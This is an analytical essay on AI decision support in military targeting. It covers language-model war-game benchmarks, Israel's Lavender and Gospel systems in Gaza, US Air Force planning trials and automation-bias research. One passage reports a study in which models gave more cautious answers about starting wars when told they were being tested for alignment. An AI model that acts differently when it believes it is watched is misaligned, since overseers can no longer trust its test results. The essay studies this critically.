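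Dann and colleagues also improve the simulator by looking for the plans on which its errors matter most and collecting data on those plans. In their experiments on control tasks, agents trained only in the improved simulators came close to the best possible real performance. A military would find this method harder to use because it can't collect some of the necessary data in peacetime. It can measure the range of a machine gun, for example, but not when a particular enemy would surrender.

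### The optimiser's curse

A similar problem arises without a simulator, whenever someone scores many options and picks the best. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimiser's curse in 2006. An estimated score is the true value plus some error. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the error raised its score, so the top plan's score is, on average, too high.

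The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The top scorer among 10 plans will then look better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the top scorer among 100 by about 2.5. If every plan is really worth 50 points and the standard deviation is 8, the top score will be about 62 among 10 plans and about 70 among 100.

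In the Air Force trial, machines produced 30 times as many options as human teams. Having more options makes it more likely that one is very good, but it also makes the top score less reliable. If the model estimates every plan equally well, it is still sensible to pick the plan with the highest score, but a mistake to trust that score. If the model's estimates are much less accurate for some plans than for others, the choice itself suffers, because plans with large errors are more likely to get the highest score. A routine plan with solid estimates can lose to an unusual one for which the model had hardly any data.

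The same effect applies to estimates of civilian harm. If a plan's score falls with each expected death, the highest-scoring plan will tend to be one whose death toll the model has underestimated. Running the same model on that plan again may repeat the error, so a useful check needs different data or a different method.

Analysts can correct the scores by pulling each one towards the average, and pulling the more uncertain ones further. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 8 and the average plan is worth 50, the best guess for a plan that scores 70 is 60. The analysts need to know how large the errors are, but they may have little evidence of this for a new kind of battle. The curse also affects reinforcement learning. Basic Q-learning tends to overestimate because the "max" in the value equation selects the highest estimate at every step.

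### What language models do with incomplete reports

A language model takes in text and estimates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. It can write a summary, a ranked list or a plan by repeating this step. Developers first train it on text, then train it further, partly on which answers people prefer. The people rating a recommendation may prefer it even if it is bad military advice.

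Specialised programs may be better than language models at fighting itself. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports on a German project that simulated battles between fleets of uncrewed vessels. Tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. Language models appeal to headquarters because they can work with almost any report or question.

Real reports have gaps and contradict each other. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40 percent of the information was removed, and to 0.52 at 60 percent. Contradictions lowered the score more than gaps did, to 0.48 when 40 percent of the details were contradicted. When reports conflicted, the models often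 followed one and ignored the other, or reduced the problem to a comparison of troop numbers. They didn't consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification.

Results were also worse against insurgents, where one model scored 0.81, than in wars between states, where it scored 0.93. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of telling who is a combatant, which is the kind of case Suchman had in mind.

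### Choosing a model as a military decision

Language models also differ in what they tend to recommend. Drinkall (2025) measured this for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

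| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Only some of these differences are statistically significant. Llama was more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once, and it chose more such strikes than Gemini. The tests found no significant difference between GPT-4o and Gemini, and the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The setting of the conflict mattered less than the model.

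Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike a casualty figure, based on the average deaths in three real attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and a strike on a hospital as 210. Across all models, the average figure for the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that behaves acceptably at the start of an exercise may not do so later.

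The numbers are less useful for predicting what these models would do in a headquarters. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison. Civilian strikes were also rare relative to the number of possible actions. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so even Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4 percent of the maximum. Still, each of those strikes targeted something like a hospital or a refugee camp, and the models faced the same choices. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk for the military that uses it.

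Newer tests broadly support this, though they measure different things. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and the models answered between 81 and 95 percent correctly. GPT-4o was among the best at 95.4 percent, but in Drinkall's simulations it had attacked civilian targets in about a third of the runs. A model can evidently pick the correct rule from a list and still break it during a long exercise, so a high score on this kind of test is weak evidence that a model's recommendations will be lawful.

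WARBENCH tested models' recommendations directly. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the situations that tested compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Most violations came from failing to identify that a legal limit applied. Military law experts wrote the marking checklists, but three of the tested language models did the marking. The models also differed in which scenarios they refused. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of them. All three closed commercial models refused those linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union. A military staff could therefore find that a model answers questions about one region but not another.

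Models may behave better in all such tests than they would in ordinary use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told them they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered every model's score, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. The descriptions of Drinkall's scenarios and WARBENCH mention no such sentence, but a model might respond to other signs of a test, so a military would need to check its behaviour in conditions that look like ordinary work.

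The leading models in WARBENCH differed only modestly in legal compliance. Models small enough to run on a laptop did much worse, complying in only 31 to 38.5 percent of cases, and compressing them to use less memory cut this to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. Units at the front may want these small models because jamming can cut off their access to a data centre. For these units, the choice of hardware could affect the legal quality of the advice more than the choice between the leading companies.

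## What the system puts in front of the commander

Whichever model a headquarters uses, its officers see only a small part of what the model computes. A program turns the model's scores into a display, and its designers decide how much it shows, in what order, and what happens if the officer changes nothing.

### How a list steers its reader

In an invented example, a model has scored 400 vehicles in a district for how closely they resemble missile launchers. With the threshold at 0.8 the screen lists 30 of them, and at 0.7 it lists 75. The officer on duty has half an hour and needs three minutes to examine each vehicle, so she gets through ten and never considers the rest. The order of the list therefore acts as a second, stricter threshold. If the software sorts by score, she carefully examines the ten vehicles that look most like launchers. If it sorted by how soon an aircraft could arrive,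 she would examine a mostly different ten with the same care.

Defaults matter most when people are busy. Suppose the software pairs each vehicle with a large bomb and the officer can pick a smaller one from a menu. Keeping the large bomb takes no effort, while changing it takes time and a reason. The system can also have a default for when the officer doesn't answer. If a strike request either lapses or goes ahead after ten minutes, depending on the setting, an officer who is away from the desk has in effect refused it or agreed to it.

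Wording and displayed confidence can also shape a commander's judgement. "One militant and ten others" and "eleven people, one of them probably a militant" can describe the same house. A label such as "likely" may cover scores of both 0.71 and 0.97. An estimate of four civilian deaths looks more certain without its range, which might be zero to fifteen. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) argues that decision-support systems present an interpretation of the military problem along with its possible solutions, and so shape what counts as a military necessity. A screen that prompts the commander to choose which target to strike first omits the earlier question of whether to strike.

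Human staffs also do all of this. For example, a planner who favours one course of action can present it between two weak ones. But a setting in shared software affects every list its users open, whereas a planner's habits affect only one headquarters.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public account of such settings in a real war comes from Gaza. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the most intense bombing campaigns of the century. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that the Israeli military used in it. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people for suspected membership of armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people on the target lists. The fourth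 tool used mobile phone data to follow the evacuation of northern Gaza.

In November 2023 the army announced that the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already told an Israeli newspaper that the army once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 conflict the machine produced 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, a 2023 investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, quotes both statements. Trabucco and Larsen cite figures in which the Gospel finds 200 targets in 10 days, while a team of 25 to 30 analysts would need 200 days to find as many. That is a 20-fold gain in speed, whereas Kochavi's numbers imply a gain of about 700-fold. The true gain is therefore uncertain, though nobody disputes that it was large.

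Speed mattered because a shortage of targets had limited earlier bombing campaigns. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had struck everything of military value within a few weeks or less. In the new war the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. One source who worked in the army's target division described going through a checklist without time to examine a target in depth, and said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Ukraine's drone crews had a similar incentive, although they earned points for confirmed hits, while these analysts were judged on the targets they proposed.

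On paper, a recommendation passed through several people before a strike. Trabucco and Larsen describe a "targeting room" with a legal adviser, an intelligence officer, an operations officer, an air force engineer and a munitions expert. A senior officer had to approve a fixed target, and the chief of staff or his deputy had to approve an attack on an individual. That last rule cannot have lasted beyond the first day of the war. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

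### Lavender's scores and the threshold

The army now needed the names of tens of thousands of junior fighters whom it had not routinely tracked. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes how the army identified them. Engineers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics, and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

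Three people familiar with the software told The Washington Post, in an account summarised by The Jerusalem Post, that a person's rating could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas's files, or often changed phone number or address. Changes of phone number and address probably became less informative once the bombing began. In October 2023 the army told 1.1 million people to leave northern Gaza, and one officer told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Unless someone adjusted the model, displacement alone could have raised a civilian's rating.

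People became targets only when their ratings passed a threshold, which varied. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that on days without enough high-scoring ones "we attacked at a lower threshold." At its peak the system listed 37,000 people. B. said the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The number of suspected militants could therefore rise by thousands without new evidence about anyone.

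Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender's list of 37,000 names also covered Islamic Jihad, so the higher total doesn't prove that thousands of the names were wrong. But the list could hardly have been accurate unless it included nearly every fighter in Gaza, even junior ones.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The 90 percent figure is more useful than a classifier's overall accuracy because the staff sampled the list itself, so it measures the share of listed people who were correctly selected.

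The check still has three weaknesses. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, so between about 2,400 and 5,000 people could have been wrongly listed at the peak. The figure also applied only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. If 10 percent of the first 27,000 names are wrong, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 names of which 30 percent are wrong, the list contains 5,700 errors, or 15 percent. Finally, the check measured affiliation with Hamas, and someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a police officer as correctly identified.

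### Twenty seconds and a house

B. felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm from a voice that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that pace, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could detect that a militant's wife now had his phone, but not that he had given it to a son or brother, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

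Later steps also had defaults. "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home, so the alert for a strike came when his family was likely to be there. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save the expensive ones. The Israeli military (IDF) told The Guardian that it chooses munitions with civilians in mind and that a clear majority of those it used were precision-guided. Both statements could be true, since junior fighters were only some of the targets.

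### The limit on civilian deaths

Israeli procedure set four limits on the number of civilian deaths a strike could risk: 0, 5, 10 or 20. In earlier wars, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and they could rarely risk ten or more deaths. The order of 7 October made 20 the standard limit. Officers told +972 Magazine that the limit for each junior militant was 15 or 20, dropped to five after a week and then rose again. To target a few senior militant commanders, the army approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

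A limit on expected civilian deaths filters the whole store of target files. One source said that when the directive was "Collateral Damage 5", his unit could act on every file that showed five expected deaths or fewer. Raising the limit to 20 makes many more files available at once, although nothing in them has changed. A house with twelve civilians in it changes from nearly always off limits to an ordinary option, and the officer who opens the file may have had no part in raising the limit.

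On 8 October the high command also ordered that strikes could endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and it removed this limit two days later. Military officials called the limit a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill.

The filter depended on an estimate of how many civilians were in each building, and Kingsley reports that officers routinely used a crude one. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 60 people lived in a building before the war and phone activity in its sector has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, the model estimates 15 civilians, which is under the limit of 20. The estimate is still 15 even if relatives have moved in and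 50 people are now sheltering there. A power cut that reduces phone use lowers the estimate further, even if nobody has left.

US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly inaccurate assessments. The army had little chance of discovering this itself, because its reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead. The estimates also went out of date. In November 2023, officers last checked a money changer's whereabouts seven hours before a strike. He had left by then, and the bomb killed two women. A commander who compared 15 with 20 did the arithmetic correctly but relied on an estimate that hardly anyone had tested.

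### The army's denial and the later reporting

The IDF rejects most of this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed lawful targets. It said it has no AI that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, that analysts must examine every target independently, and that commanders weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm for each target. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, objects that the press reports rely on unidentified sources.

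The claim that the army has no such predictive tool is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, months before the war, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions, but in footage obtained by +972 Magazine he says, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) also observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

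The evidence that the army permitted more civilian deaths is also strong. The Times verified the military orders with officers who knew their content, and the army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. This confirmed the central part of what the anonymous officers had told +972 Magazine eight months earlier about civilian deaths.

The account of how officers used Lavender is less certain. The figure of 37,000 comes from four anonymous sources, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one man's description of his own work. The Times gives a more mixed picture. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that held phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants, and at least eight officers said that checks differed between units. Some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role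 in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The dispute over whether Lavender was a scoring system or a database may be partly about words. A database can store scores that another program produced. An officer who looks up a name in it will see a record, which could make a statistical guess look like something an analyst had already established.

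The sources for the first account also disagree about timing. They say the army gave permission to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Yet one of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said the full list came into use a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. These officers may have served in different units, but they can't all be describing the whole army. The best-supported reading is that some units treated a listing as proof while others did not. The number of people who died because of a wrong listing is unknown.

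### The Air Force's planning experiments

Lavender produced targets. The US Air Force has tested software for the next step, planning how to strike a target. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The results are public and come from named officers, but the Air Force was reporting scores from its own experiments.

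In DASH-2, the weapon-matching trial, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude said afterwards that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer without experience of that weapon could easily approve such a plan.

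The official account was more positive. Henley, who writes for the Air Force's public affairs office, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true, because human plans can fail as well.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that American, Canadian and British personnel at DASH-3 in September took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable.

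The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical staff. The best human team might have scored much higher than 48 percent, and the average tool much lower than 97 percent. The best tool's score is relevant because an air force would buy that tool, but the winner of a single contest has usually had some luck, so its score on new problems would be a better guide.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages long, but the company that made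 the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operations, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that the software has stopped making the kind of mistake the general described. Still, 97 against 48 is a wide margin, and unfamiliar tasks and tidy data probably do not explain all of it.

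### Three hundred plans for one problem

In DASH-2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review those for a single problem and 100 hours to review them all, far longer than the chance to strike is likely to last.

Another algorithm has to choose which plans the officer reads. It needs its own objective function, and the plans it puts first will tend to be overrated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

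This gets worse when many plans share the same mistake. Suppose that 90 of the 300 plans use the infrared weapon and will fail in cloud. If the program picked ten plans at random, about three of them would be bad. But if the infrared weapon is also the cheapest and the closest to hand, a program that ignores the weather would rank those plans first. The officer would then see ten plans that all fail for the same reason, and might even be reassured by how similar they are.

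An officer who notices the problem can exclude the weapon and have ten new plans in eight seconds, whereas a human staff would need another quarter of an hour. This speed is a safeguard only if the screen shows her which sensor the weapon uses and she knows enough about the weapon to spot the error.

### When more options mean more choice

Ohlund argues that the software widens the commander's choice. A bomber can approach from several directions, and each route brings its own risks and needs different support from tankers, jamming or cyber operations. Software can work through many of these combinations, and the commander can keep several open as the situation changes. A commander whose staff has produced only three plans, some of which won't work, has little choice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, was sceptical at first but came to see the tools' output as a good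 starting point, though some of it was only "about 80% solutions."

The argument that offering several plans preserves the commander's control is strong when the plans differ in ways the commander cares about and the staff have time to check them. Three hundred plans that vary only in take-off time offer less choice than three that use different routes. A program could show the best plan for each route, the plan with the lowest expected civilian harm, and a plan that waits, instead of the ten highest-scoring plans. The commander would then see what they would have to give up for a higher score.

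Defenders of the Israeli tools make a similar case. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions by combining intelligence about a potential target. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army told The Washington Post its tools had reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate. That is plausible for an analyst who uses a database to look for evidence both for and against a suspicion, but much harder to accept for a unit that treated the listing as proof.

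Lengthening a list of targets also has a different effect from lengthening a list of plans. The commander picks only one plan for a mission, so a longer list gives more choice and need not lead to more strikes. But an officer can approve one target after another for as long as there are bombs, so a longer list can mean more strikes and less time to consider each. One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that when the army called off an attack, nobody cared and the staff moved straight on to the next name, because "you have another 36,000 waiting."

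## What human review adds to a machine recommendation

An officer who can reject a recommendation has some control over it, but how much depends on what the officer rejects. In a hypothetical example, a system recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of which are wrong. A reviewer stops 20 of the wrong strikes and, by mistake, 9 of the right ones. The force then carries out 971 strikes, 80 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. The reviewer changed the outcome of only 29 of the 1,000 recommendations.

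Preventing 20 wrong strikes could save dozens of lives, so this reviewer is worth having. The reviewer also has some skill, since stopping 29 strikes at random would have prevented only about three wrong ones. But four out of five wrong strikes still passed review, and an official could truthfully say that a human had approved each one.

A different reviewer, who decided on each recommendation by tossing a coin, would change about 500 outcomes and leave the error rate at 10 percent. A person can therefore have a lot of influence on outcomes without improving them.

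### Measuring the human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure the influence. For a system that labels objects as targets or non-targets, while a person decides whether to strike, their formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the system's label and Z is the final outcome, strike or no strike. H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. It equals the sum of p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, with the sign reversed, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen object will be struck. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The label can't account for this remainder, so it is counted in the formula as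 the person's contribution. The result is 0 if the label fully determines the outcome and 1 if knowing the label doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

To apply this to the invented example, we also need to know how many vehicles the system examined and did not flag. Suppose it examined 10,000 vehicles and flagged 1,000, and nobody struck any of the other 9,000. A randomly chosen vehicle then has a 9.71 percent chance of being struck, which gives an H(Z) of 0.460 bits. Among the flagged vehicles the chance is 97.1 percent, which gives 0.189 bits, and among the rest there is no uncertainty. Since one vehicle in ten is flagged, H(Z|Y) is 0.0189 bits. The human share is 0.0189 / 0.460, or about 4 percent.

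If the reviewer also searches the 9,000 unflagged vehicles and orders strikes on 90 of them, the human share rises to 19 percent. Much of a person's potential influence lies in reviewing what the software did not flag, and an officer who works only from a list of recommendations cannot exercise it.

The measure has serious limits. The coin-tossing reviewer scores 35 percent, far more than the careful one, because the formula doesn't account for whether the person's changes are any good. The result also depends on which objects the analyst counts. If the system had flagged the same 1,000 vehicles out of 100,000, the careful reviewer's share would drop to 2.4 percent for the same work. If the analyst counted only the flagged vehicles, every vehicle would have the same label and the share would be 100 percent. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine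 who was responsible for a particular strike. Douer and Meyer add that their version assumes stable conditions and leaves out time pressure.

The model is more useful for comparing designs. Douer and Meyer calculated what an ideally rational reviewer would do if they knew how good the system was and had separate information about the target. When the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the human share drops below 20 percent, because a rational reviewer mostly follows the system. The model gives the same result whether the person must approve each strike or can only veto it.

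The share rises again if the person and the system's designers weigh mistakes differently. With a system three times as good as the person, the share is under 10 percent when they weigh mistakes alike, but 40 to 50 percent when their standards for calling something a target differ more than tenfold. An officer who minds killing civilians much more than the designers did has good reason to overrule even a very accurate system.

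### When more human influence makes things worse

Real people are not ideal reviewers, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed a system's verdict. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 69 percent of items correctly and one that classified 87 percent correctly. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped more, which made the task harder.

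| Student's task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except for the students who had the harder task and the stronger system. They should have followed the system almost every time, but they kept relying on their own eyes. As a result, they were worse than the system alone at telling good items from defective ones.

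So more human influence can mean more mistakes, but that doesn't imply that an army should remove the reviewer. These students had the same goal as the system and knew nothing about the item except the length of a rectangle, whereas an officer may know that a convoy is due to pass or that the system has never seen this type of vehicle. The experiment does suggest that a reviewer who sees the same target less clearly than the system, and knows nothing else about it, will not make strikes more accurate.

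### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as firing because a screen wrongly shows an enemy, or errors of omission, such as overlooking an enemy because no alarm sounded.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether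 the advice was right.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, where this mistake was impossible. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Both groups appeared to reject right advice far more often, in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures are probably misleading. Only about half the advice was right, so 44.4 percent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes everyone who kept their answer, even people who had already given the right one. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from other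 reasons for not switching. The cadets' figure is therefore poor evidence that soldiers are averse to algorithms.

The result on automation bias is more solid, but it comes from a short online survey of cadets, not from officers at war. The task had two possible answers and no consequences. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. An analyst risks this kind of error by skipping the frames without yellow boxes.

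The reason for the cadets' advantage is also unclear. They were much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. They also knew more about AI. But the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both factors, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. The advantage might come from military training, the kind of person who attends West Point, or the three years between the two surveys.

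The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier and much larger study that tested 9,000 adults. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

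That explanation is plausible, but the rate includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25 to 16 percent could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### When the reviewer has nothing to check

People deferred to the machine much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them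 that a mistake could kill children. The robot told them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67 percent of the time in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent, worse than chance, in the second. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed their answer 65 percent of the time even when the robot was a box-like machine that responded in text.

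These figures aren't directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 percent, which includes rounds where the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. If first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets gave up a right answer in roughly 11 percent of cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, and the public in roughly 35 percent. Both rates are still well below those for the drone mission.

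A difference between the tasks probably explains part of the gap. Cadets unsure about an aircraft could compare the picture with a guide to wing and tail shapes. In the drone mission, the symbol had disappeared, and participants had only a faint memory to weigh against the answer of a robot they believed was better at the task. Deferring to the robot made sense given that belief, but they had no evidence for it because they never learned whether any answer was right. An officer who listens to a voice for 20 seconds before approving a strike, as one described doing in Gaza, is closer to the position of the drone participants than to that of the cadets with their guide.

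Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and participants did not have to be soldiers. Two results suggest that people still took the task seriously. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, and those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it.

Advice can also change people's moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. The assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30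 of the 62 changed their answer. When it then advised them to protect civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again.

Cadets changed their first answer about as often when the robot advised them (49 percent) as when the human did (48 percent). Commanders have always had advisers, and this experiment gives no evidence that a machine sways cadets more easily than a colleague does. No comparison group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they had second thoughts. But if advice can change about half of a group's answers on how many civilians to sacrifice, a commander's final approval may partly reflect the values built into the recommendation.

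### Whether people and machines do better together

Most arguments for human review assume that a person and a machine together will make fewer mistakes than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments. In over 95 percent of the setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as happens in targeting.

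The results are in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When the human was better alone, the combination beat the human by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding a human made the result worse by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI classified 73 percent of bird pictures correctly and people classified 81 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. The same AI design was also 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people alone scored 55 percent and the combination scored 69. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

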